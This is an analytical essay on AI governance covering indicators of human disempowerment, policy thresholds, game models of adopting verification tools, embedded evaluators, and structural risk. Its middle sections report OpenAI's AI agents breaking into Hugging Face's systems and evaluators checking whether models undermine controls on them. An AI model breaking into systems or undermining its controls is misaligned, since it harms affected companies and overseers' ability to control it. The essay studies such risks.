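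The indicators would move differently from one another if the forecast came true. Suppose a country produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. AI then doubles output to 200, while wages stay at 60. Labour's share has halved to 30%, although no worker is poorer. If the government taxes AI companies and gives the money to households, consumer spending could stay at 70% of output, or 140. Someone tracking only that percentage would see no change, even though 80 of the 140 did not come from work. Wages can mislead too. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before AI can do every task.

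They therefore proposed several new indicators:

- AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital
- the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision
- the share of popular books, videos and other content that AI mostly creates
- the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces
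- the participation of AI in lobbying, which could turn economic power into political power.

Kulveit and colleagues gave no baseline for most of their indicators and did not say where the dangerous thresholds lie. For some indicators, it is unclear whether a rise would be good or bad. Laws might become more complex because AI drafts them, but AI might also help citizens understand them. The argument about oil states suggests another indicator that they didn't list, the share of government revenue that comes from people's work. Finance ministries already collect this figure, and it would fall early if a state began to rely on AI companies for its revenue. To measure lost skill across a population, governments could use the regular tests of numeracy, literacy and attention that Critch and Krueger wanted.

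These indicators have no common unit, so a percentage of income can't be added to a percentage of court rulings to give a total for human influence. Kulveit and colleagues conceded that many of the systems they want to measure also lack an outside reference point. A government can still act on the indicators separately, as it does with unemployment and inflation. The harder problem is that most of them measure the presence of AI, which doesn't necessarily mean that humans have lost control.

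Human influence over particular decisions can be tested more directly. Suppose officials at a benefits office approve 98 of every 100 decisions that an AI system recommends. The AI may be nearly always right, or the officials may have stopped checking. To find out, the office could plant 50 recommendations that it knows are wrong. If the officials reject 45 of them, their judgement still determines the outcome in most cases. If they reject only five, the AI is making the decisions, whatever the formal procedure is. This test wouldn't work for a whole culture or economy, but it could be used in courts, hospitals and government departments, where much of the power in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario lies.

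### Decisions that a threshold could trigger

Even an excellent indicator doesn't reduce risk by itself. Kulveit and colleagues expected that limits on AI would cost money and that companies would try to get around them. Measurement helps if somebody decides in advance what will happen when an indicator passes a certain level, because otherwise it is easy to postpone an expensive decision while people argue about whether the problem is serious yet. The thresholds below are illustrations, and nobody has yet worked out the right values.

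| Measure | Possible threshold | Decision it would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' detection rate without AI | 5 points below the rate before AI | The hospital schedules regular sessions without AI |
| Share of a company's AI research that AI leads | 50%, or any area at AL5 | The company stops giving its agents more autonomy until outsiders have reviewed its safeguards |
| Planted errors that officials catch | Below 80% | The department gives each official fewer cases, or returns the decisions to people |
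| Labour's share of income | Below 50% for three years | The government raises taxes on AI revenue and subsidises human work |

The second row is closest to a current dispute. thezvi, a blogger who follows the AI industry, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it may be necessary to limit how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI. Amodei also repeated that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision. That judgement concerns AL5, but a threshold there might come too late. METR objected in its review of the February report that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A trigger based on the share of work at AL4, or on the measured speed of progress, would give more warning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has called for companies to report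 to the government how much of their AI research they have automated, which would let officials set such a trigger.

A threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients and performs 100 colonoscopies in each of two periods. Even if the doctor's skill doesn't change, the measured rate will fall by six points or more about one time in six. The Norwegian researchers calculated that they needed 688 procedures per phase for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. A hospital should therefore apply the rule to groups of doctors, or it will often send individuals for retraining because of chance variation.

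Companies would have an incentive to manipulate the figures. A laboratory close to the 50% limit could relabel some of its AI-led work as collaboration, and checks on data centres could show how much computing its agents used but not how closely people supervised them. Embedded evaluators would have a better chance of noticing the relabelling. The threshold would also put the laboratory at a disadvantage if its rivals had no similar rule. Kulveit and colleagues expected the same problem between countries, since a country that gave up the benefits of AI to preserve its citizens' influence could end up among stronger economies that had kept those benefits.

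For the economic thresholds, timing may matter more than accuracy. A government that still relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to act when labour's share of income falls to 50%. If it waits until the share is 10%, it will depend mostly on the AI companies that would pay the new tax. Kulveit and colleagues also warned that redistribution makes people depend more on the state. Subsidising human work would avoid some of this dependence, because people would keep jobs that the state and the economy still needed, but the subsidy would become more expensive every year as AI improved.

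## Can these tools be adopted without an agreement first?

Network taps, shared signing keys and readable programs could help rivals trust one another, but most of these tools do little until the other rivals adopt them too. Adopting them together takes an agreement, which is hard to reach without the trust that the tools are meant to build.

### Ten firms and a threshold

Suppose each of ten AI firms can pay 2 to install equipment that lets the others check its work. Each adopter gains 5 if at least six firms adopt, since a smaller group couldn't hold the industry to any standard. Firms that don't adopt get nothing. An adopter therefore ends up with 3 if at least five others adopt and −2 if they don't.

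The only stable outcomes are that no firm adopts or that all ten do. If nobody has adopted, a firm that goes first loses 2. If all ten have adopted, a firm that drops out goes from 3 to 0. With one to five adopters, each adopter is losing 2 and wants to quit. With six to nine, each remaining firm could gain 3 by joining. The firms can get stuck with no adoption and earn nothing, even though all ten would prefer full adoption, which gives them 30 in total.

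Whether a firm should adopt depends on the probability *q* it assigns to at least five of the other nine adopting. Adopting is worth 5*q* − 2, so the firm should adopt when *q* is above 40%.

Adoption is easier if it brings a private benefit, one that a firm gets whatever the others do. If the benefit is worth more than 2, a firm will adopt alone. If it is worth 1, the firm needs to be only 20% confident that the others will adopt, instead of 40%. Not every firm needs the benefit, because once five have adopted, a sixth gains 3 by adopting too, and so does each firm after that. A government could pay five firms slightly more than 2 each, and stop paying once the other five had followed without payment.

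The firms could also sign a pledge that binds them only once six have signed. A signatory gets 3 if the pledge takes effect and loses nothing if it doesn't, so signing is never worse than refusing. A government could instead require adoption. A fine above 2 makes every firm adopt, and a smaller fine lowers how confident each firm must be that enough others will adopt, just as a small private benefit does.

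This assumes that firms outside the group gain nothing, but if the equipment makes a disaster less likely, everybody gains. Suppose all ten firms get the 5 once six have adopted. Outsiders then get 5, and adopters get 3 after paying 2. The stable outcomes are no adopters or exactly six, because a seventh adopter would pay 2 for nothing, and if one of the six left, the benefit would be lost. Each firm would like to be one of the four that don't pay, so it has a reason to wait. A pledge that requires all ten signatures removes that reason, but it also lets any one firm block the pledge.

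### What an adopter gets alone

The tools in earlier sections differ widely in their private benefit.

| Tool | What one adopter gets alone | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves with attestation | Customers who worry about their data | Chips that rival states both trust |
| Location checks on chips | Evidence for US export audits | Access to the rival's own chips |
| Measures of dependence on AI | Early warning of its own lost skills | Similar limits on competitors |
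| Sensors and recomputation in data centres | Prototypes and practice | A rival that accepts the same checks |
| Chips with shared keys | Nothing, and a new vulnerability | Joint control from the start |

The tools at the top of the table are spreading without a treaty. Companies sell confidential computing because customers pay for it. Location checks depend more on outside rules. Nvidia requires them of foreign cloud providers because of US export controls. In both cases, however, the version being adopted does little for rival states.

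One country or company can build data-centre checks, but it gains little by using them alone. A government that let foreign inspectors put sensors on its chips without getting similar access in return would only give away information. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that examined the state of verification research, judged that most of this technology is too far from commercial sale for industry to develop by itself. It also suggested that, without a treaty, AI companies could prove to one another that none of them trains models on dangerous virology data, a precaution that may be worthwhile only if they all take it. The companies would be in the same position as those in the ten-firm game, so they would still have to reach the threshold.

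Shared keys are the hardest case because a country whose rival could halt its chips would be worse off until the rival's chips were under the same control. Paying a few countries to go first wouldn't start a chain of adoption, since each would demand a very high price for taking that risk. Both sides would have to switch together, under a conditional agreement that each could check.

### Building before the treaty

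The nuclear test ban offers some support for building tools first. Project Vela and the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty were both operating before negotiators had finished the treaties they served, and Vela's results softened American demands for inspections. IFP cites Vela as a precedent for a research programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, formerly ARPA). It describes Vela as a project to verify compliance with the 1963 treaty, but Vela's start before that treaty was finished supports IFP's case more strongly.

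Two features of the precedent weaken the comparison. Negotiations were already under way, so Vela's scientists knew what they had to detect. Seismometers were also very useful to the United States alone, because it could learn about Soviet tests whether or not the Soviet Union cooperated.

The nearest equivalent in AI is monitoring from a distance. IFP wants intelligence agencies to track where foreign competitors keep their computing power and how they use it, through satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and chip sales records. Like seismometers, these methods would be useful to the country using them even without an agreement. But they are much better at finding a data centre than at showing what its chips compute.

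The record after 1963 counts against relying on tools alone, since a comprehensive treaty came decades after outside monitoring was good enough for one.

### The July letter and the September pledges

In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI research, but not yet for a slowdown. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that the signatories came from every US frontier AI company, and that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. Supporting the letter was easy for the companies because it did not bind them to anything. IFP noted that the letter gave no specific evidence for its claims that AI research is close to full automation and that this would be dangerous.

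In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the same month as the letter. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

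The order matters because Amodei expected voluntary standards to work better once embedded evaluators could verify them. He also warned that some coordination among competitors faces legal obstacles and needs government support. Anthropic took the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

A company that takes this step alone does get something for it. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, he said. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. (Mowshowitz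 blogs as thezvi.)

### What the evaluators received

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, the non-profit that had measured Anthropic's use of AI in research, was starting to receive employee-like access. OpenAI announced its own programme of access for outside evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
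|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture also working as evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Six METR staff have offices, company hardware and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Each group gets what its assessment needs |
| Publication | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can make limited redactions | OpenAI redacts confidential information |

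The details about METR come from what Anthropic told reporters, in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Some of the details about OpenAI come from an evaluator, Apollo Research. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

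Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly abandoning the pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

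Part of the gap may exist because recruits and journalists can easily see whether a company has evaluators, but not how much those evaluators can read. A company that copies a rival's practice can therefore get much of the credit while giving its evaluators less access. Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access reduces this problem, because it lets outsiders compare the depth of access. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has not delivered fully employee-like access either, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

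OpenAI had other reasons to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI linked the assessments to an agreement it had signed at the White House. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating to the weaker commitment.

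### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed that agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The signatories "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits, but the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

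Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements that the US government negotiates with companies when a foreign investment raises security concerns. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article, written by someone who worked on such agreements, argues that nothing in the accord compels the companies to act or changes their commercial incentives.

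In the ten-firm model, the accord is a rule with a fine of zero. Such a rule can still help by making each firm more confident that the others will adopt, and both OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned the accord when they announced their evaluators. But a company that expects to gain by staying out faces no penalty for doing so.

### Amodei's second essay

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a binding rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, summarises:

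- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Every company would admit independent evaluators with access close to that of employees.
- After a large gain in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor.
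- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards.

Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It began testing a 14-day waiting period, during which a new frontier model can help with safety and security research but not with making more capable models.

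Anthropic's own experiment lasts 14 days, while the waiting period Amodei wants for everyone is four to six times as long. Competition may explain the difference, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. A legal requirement would delay every company it covers, but an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming what a company does alone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. The blogger still believes Anthropic did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff inside the company, might also be able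 to confirm the dates.

Companies would also need a common measure of how fast they are going. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed using perplexity for pacing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. As with Anthropic's automation index, OpenAI chose the measure and produced the numbers itself.

Others thought Amodei's proposals were too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an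 international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### Washington and Beijing

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, China's foreign ministry announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to continue the talks when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in mid-November. The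 presidents were also due to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the September results might already be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

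### A consortium, prizes and a pilot data centre

IFP's proposals don't require anyone to promise restraint. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to lead an AI Verification Consortium together with industry. The consortium would decide which facts about computing work need checking and by when, give grants to technical teams, and collect hardware from AI companies for shared test sites. IFP thinks philanthropists could run the consortium without the government, but it prefers government involvement because officials can bring rival companies together and know what an international agreement would have to verify.

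Small prizes would go to whoever solves a well-defined problem, such as identifying what a chip is computing from its power use or producing cryptographic proofs faster. The larger prize, the contest over mock agreements described earlier, would supply the hardware. The pilot data centre would answer users' requests, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat its checks.

In the model, these projects would lower the cost of adoption, which is 2. Cutting it to 1 would halve the confidence a firm needs in its rivals, from 40% to 20%. IFP also required that its proposals be cheap or useful even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless, and that they not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. These requirements give governments a reason to start before they agree on how large the danger is.

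### Verification and the wish for restraint

IFP mainly argues from nuclear arms control that parties often won't enter an agreement unless they can verify it. The 1963 test ban partly supports this, since each side signed knowing that it could monitor the other from outside. But verification can only protect a deal that the parties want. In the first section's payoff table, mutual restraint gives each side 3 and a race gives each side 1. If one side is confident of winning the race, it might value the race at 4 instead. It would then refuse the deal even if the inspector caught every violation.

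Better tools can still make an agreement possible when interest is weak, by lowering the cost of adoption. A firm that would gain only 1 from joint adoption won't pay 2 for it, but it would pay 0.5. Vela's effect on the inspection dispute fits this pattern, although Vela wasn't enough to settle the dispute.

The strongest reason to build these tools early is that interest in restraint can appear much faster than the tools can be built. Amodei said that two developments over a few months, including the Hugging Face attack, had changed his mind. Some tools, such as chips that enforce rules, are still years away. IFP expects that if governments suddenly wanted a deal before the tools were ready, they would have to rely on mass inspections, spying or shutting down data centres.

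For a deal with China, Chinese engineers would also have to trust American tools. IFP recommends using the new dialogue to prepare verification measures together, which would let both sides test the equipment before either had to depend on it. The plans Bessent described in November covered model testing and incident alerts, but not joint work on verification.

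## Do these tools change structure?

If rival companies or states installed these tools together, they would have better equipment but not obviously different incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test is whether a risk would remain if a single participant behaved better. The matching test for a tool is whether it changes the choices of every participant, including those who don't want to behave better.

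### Changing what rivals know and can promise

The argument that these tools change structure comes from game theory, where a structure consists of the players' options, what each player knows and what each outcome is worth. A tool that alters any of these literally changes the structure. In the first section's payoff table, an inspector who catches at least half of all cheats makes compliance the selfish choice for both players, though neither has become kinder.

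Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply similar reasoning to states. Both work at MIRI, and Scher helped write its draft agreement. They want the world to build an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development) before governments want to use it. People disagree about whether a halt is needed, but Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity could carry one out if it chose to.

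Even an unused off switch might affect a race, because companies and governments often justify racing by saying nobody can stop the others, and that excuse weakens once a halt is feasible. But only part of the Off Switch is technical, and Barnett and Scher do not claim that sensors and chips would work without laws and institutions.

### When governments don't want an agreement

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the main obstacle is political. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to constrain them through a treaty. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. Many other countries depend on American or Chinese technology and worry about losing access to it. Better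 summits and clearer principles would not remove these conflicts of interest, so rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction too damaging.

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, agrees that attempts to build international institutions in advance have mostly stalled. He is less hopeful that a crisis will help, because he thinks a "wake-up call" becomes less likely as policymakers get used to AI progress.

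Nuclear locks show how a tool can fail without political support. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that the armed forces resented the locks, took years to install them properly, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. A government that disliked shared control of its AI chips could find similar ways to comply in name only.

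The evidence that crises help is mixed. Wilkinson and colleagues compared three:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** hurt every major economy at once, and officials understood how it was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter capital rules for banks.
- **WannaCry**, a 2017 attack that locked computer files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction.
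- **COVID-19** did enormous harm, but governments disputed its origin and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The pandemic produced almost no lasting international system for handling similar threats.

Wilkinson and colleagues chose these cases for their variety, so the comparison can't show how often crises lead to good rules, but it does suggest which crises might. The Hugging Face attack did not harm the major powers equally, and the agreement that American companies signed two months later was voluntary.

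Wilkinson and colleagues still want governments to prepare tools. Chatham House's case studies suggest that crises mostly speed up the use of institutions that already exist, and that the chance for political action soon passes. American officials, for instance, drafted an amendment on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (gases used for cooling) years before other countries were ready to adopt it in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend draft treaties, shutdown procedures and more investment in hardware governance, which overlap heavily with what Barnett and Scher want to build. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, object to waiting for a crisis at all, and urged governments at UN meetings in July to start building an international AI agency.

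China's objection is the best test of whether the obstacle is political will or technical means. Chatham House lists it among the political barriers, but it concerns a particular method of checking. Enclaves and cryptographic proofs can let outsiders confirm some facts about a model without receiving its weights. Better versions of these tools would remove part of the obstacle if Chinese officials are sincere about secrecy, but if secrecy is a pretext, they will find another reason to refuse.

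### Tools that strengthen whoever controls them

A tool could also change the structure for the worse. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner compares technologies to laws, because both arrange how people live together for a long time. He argues that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and that money, equipment and habit later make the choice hard to reverse.

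Winner's best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which he says the planner Robert Moses designed to keep buses, and therefore poorer passengers, off his parkways. Historians have since disputed that account. The mechanical tomato harvester is a better example of structural harm, because nobody accused its developers at the University of California of plotting to cause it. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it well. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

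Checks on AI could have a similar effect. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% from one with $100 million. Small developers might close or sell themselves to large ones, even if every inspector were honest.

Winner also separated technologies that require a certain kind of authority from those that merely suit it. He argued that the atom bomb requires a strict chain of command under any government. Chips that can be controlled remotely require somebody to hold the keys, but engineers can divide the keys among many holders. Central control is therefore easy but not inevitable, and governments would have to decide whether to centralize it before the first chips ship.

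Winner feared that widespread use of plutonium as reactor fuel would lead to wiretaps, informers and background checks to prevent theft. Opponents of chip controls fear similar surveillance. Supporters can answer that in Winner's example the dangerous material creates the demand for surveillance. If governments come to see advanced AI as equally dangerous, they will watch people anyway, and a proof that reveals one fact is less intrusive than a search. This is a good defence of private proofs but a weaker one of remote shut-off, which gives governments a new power.

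Barnett and Scher partly concede this point. Based on their own judgement, they rate the risk of a lasting bad regime, such as a global dictatorship, as medium under both their Off Switch plan and today's light regulation, and high under a plan in which the US government races for control of AI.

### The order in which technologies arrive

Other researchers focus on when technologies are developed. "Differential technological development" means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make them safer. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), uses low-emission energy as its model of a technology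 advanced to prevent harm.

Sandberg, another co-author, starts from the premise that it is hard to ban a technology permanently. In his survey of past attempts, bans tended to work when a technology needed large, visible facilities, few people wanted it, or one body made the decisions. Advanced AI still needs large data centres, but many people want it and many organisations develop it. If somebody will probably build it eventually, people can still influence whether the safety tools exist first. Sandberg counts trustworthy verification methods among those tools.

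Solar power is his most encouraging precedent. The price of a panel fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. If monitoring hardware followed the same curve, its price would fall by almost 90% between the first thousand units and the first million. But few customers want hardware for monitoring a treaty before the treaty exists, whereas solar panels had buyers who wanted electricity.

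Starting work on a safety tool is also easier than starting a ban, because one willing funder may be enough. If ten funders independently consider a useful project, and each has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all ten reject it is only about 3%. Getting rivals to adopt the result is harder. If a tool works only if two states both adopt it, and each independently has a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that both do is 9%.

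Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related strategy called defensive acceleration in 2023. He wants people to invest heavily in technologies that favour defence over attack, and prefers those that don't concentrate power. His approach tries to avoid the danger Winner described. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about it because some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

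Speeding up safety tools may not be enough if the dangerous technology spreads faster. In the economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), harms can become harder to reduce as a technology's scale grows. As an illustration, if researchers have a 20% chance each year of solving a problem while AI use is limited, and a 5% chance once it is everywhere, their chance of success within three years is 49% in the first case and 14% in the second. But delaying several risky technologies may take more coordination than the world can manage, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out.

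Sandberg also borrows three conditions for a successful technical fix from the policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson. The fix should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to judge its success by clear criteria, and it should improve on technology that already exists. Seismic monitoring met these conditions fairly well. Software for group decisions meets the second less easily, because people disagree about what makes a decision good.

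### The eight cases compared

The table applies the one-agent test to each case. The second column uses the four functions from the first section: informing, binding, deciding and measuring.

| Case | Function | What changes for every party | What must already be in place | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI agents | Binding, if contracts come with the skill | Nothing from skill alone; contracts change the payoffs | Someone to enforce contracts | Firms that want to fix prices |
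| Programs that commit | Binding | Cheating a matching program no longer pays | A computer both sides trust | Whoever commits to a threat first |
| Nuclear test detection | Informing | A secret test will probably come to light | A credible response to cheating | Inspectors who spy |
| Data-centre checks | Informing | Hidden training becomes riskier | Access to sites and a list of chips | Inspectors who steal secrets |
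| Private proofs | Informing | Each side can support a claim without giving up its data | Agreement on which claim matters | Companies that choose an easy test |
| Verifiable chips | Informing and binding | Covered chips record or block forbidden work | Shared keys and few uncovered chips | Key holders |
| Software for group decisions | Deciding | Everyone can see what opposing groups accept | An authority willing to act on it | Organisers who set the question |
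| Measures of dependence on AI | Measuring | Everyone can see a loss that was hidden | A limit that also binds competitors | Companies that choose the measure |

Binding tools change structure most clearly, because they remove options even from a party that would like to cheat. Detection changes it if somebody punishes the cheating it finds. Skill at cooperation isn't enough by itself, since an agent that limits its catch on a shared lake leaves more fish for the others. Measurement isn't enough by itself either, because a company might learn that its staff are losing skills and still have to keep pace with competitors that don't care.

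Most entries in the fourth column depend on a political decision, which supports Wilkinson and colleagues. But those decisions would achieve less without the changes in the third column. Governments can ban hidden training runs today, but they would have trouble finding one without data-centre checks.

### A rival that expects a lasting lead

Checks help rivals who would both accept restraint, but not one that expects to win. How confident such a rival has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose winning a race for advanced AI is worth 8 to a state and losing is worth −6. At even odds, the race is worth 1 to each side, as in the first section's payoff table, and mutual restraint is again worth 3. A state that puts its chance of winning at *w* values the race at

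8*w* − 6(1 − *w*) = 14*w* − 6.

The state prefers racing when *w* is above 9/14, or about 64%. A perfect inspector doesn't change this, because the state would refuse the agreement openly and have nothing to hide.

Information can still matter if a state's confidence in winning is mistaken. When two states each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, at least one of them is wrong. A shared, credible measure of their progress might bring a mistaken state back to negotiations. If one state does have a 70% chance, the measure will confirm its lead. Racing is then worth 3.8 to the leader and −1.8 to its rival.

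The rival could still offer the leader a concession worth 1 in return for restraint, which would leave the leader with 4 and the rival with 2. Both would be better off than in a race, but the leader would have to trust the rival to keep honoring the concession after the lead was gone. A way to make binding promises would therefore be more useful here than an inspector. No tool in the table can yet bind a state to a trade concession.

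Greater visibility could even be dangerous. Barnett and Scher describe a situation in which states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. The threats work only if each state can see what the others are doing, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too, since equipment built to reassure a rival could also help it choose targets.

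### Harm that nobody chose

Some structural harm involves no cheating. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023), who co-wrote ARCHES, compares most of the extinction risk from AI to climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, Krueger observes, but many people will accept some risk to it for a large personal benefit. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a war in which each side's AI tries to win as instructed, and the crossfire kills everyone. Neither AI has malfunctioned, and Byrnes wouldn't necessarily call either side a bad actor.

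Critch described a slower version in a 2021 essay on multipolar failure, a catastrophe that many powerful parties cause together and none of them controls. In one of his stories, companies hand more and more management to AI because automated firms make deals faster. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, and firms that keep people in charge lose business. Eventually the automated economy uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, because if any one firm dropped out, another would take its place.

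Reliable AI advisers of the kind Christiano imagined could warn companies of the danger, but a warning alone doesn't help a company that would go bankrupt if it slowed down before its competitors. In Critch's story, attestation could show that every firm above a certain size keeps a person in charge of large decisions, and meters could enforce limits on water and land use. Both tools would need a law that covers all the competitors, including foreign ones.

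Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) gives a more general account, separating structural risks into those that begin with social conditions, those that begin with an AI system, and feedback loops between the two. Kilian admits that it is often hard to say whether the social conditions or the AI system came first. The table takes three loops from his examples and adds possible tools.

| Loop | Where a tool could cut it | What would remain |
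|---|---|---|
| Distrust leads armies to adopt AI quickly, and this increases distrust | Attestation could show which software a system runs | Fear of weapons that a rival openly declares |
| Competition leads to early release, and each release puts pressure on rivals | Evaluators could confirm that every company is waiting | The reward for being first |
| AI's past outputs become inputs to its later decisions, and choices narrow | Deliberate trials of options the AI rejects | People's habit of deferring to the AI |

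A single organisation can break the last of these loops without waiting for its rivals. For example, a bank that lends only to applicants its AI approves never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the AI's mistakes about them never appear in its data. If the bank approved a random 2% of the rejected applicants, it could compare their repayments with the AI's predictions. It would lose some money on bad loans but find out whether the AI was rejecting people who would have repaid.

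The military loop is the hardest to break, because a single act can speed it up suddenly. Kilian writes that before the First World War all sides thought unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable, but others followed once Germany had begun it. A tool that shows gradual preparation would give governments some time to respond. After the first use, they would need a way of stopping that both sides trusted.

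### Evidence for each view

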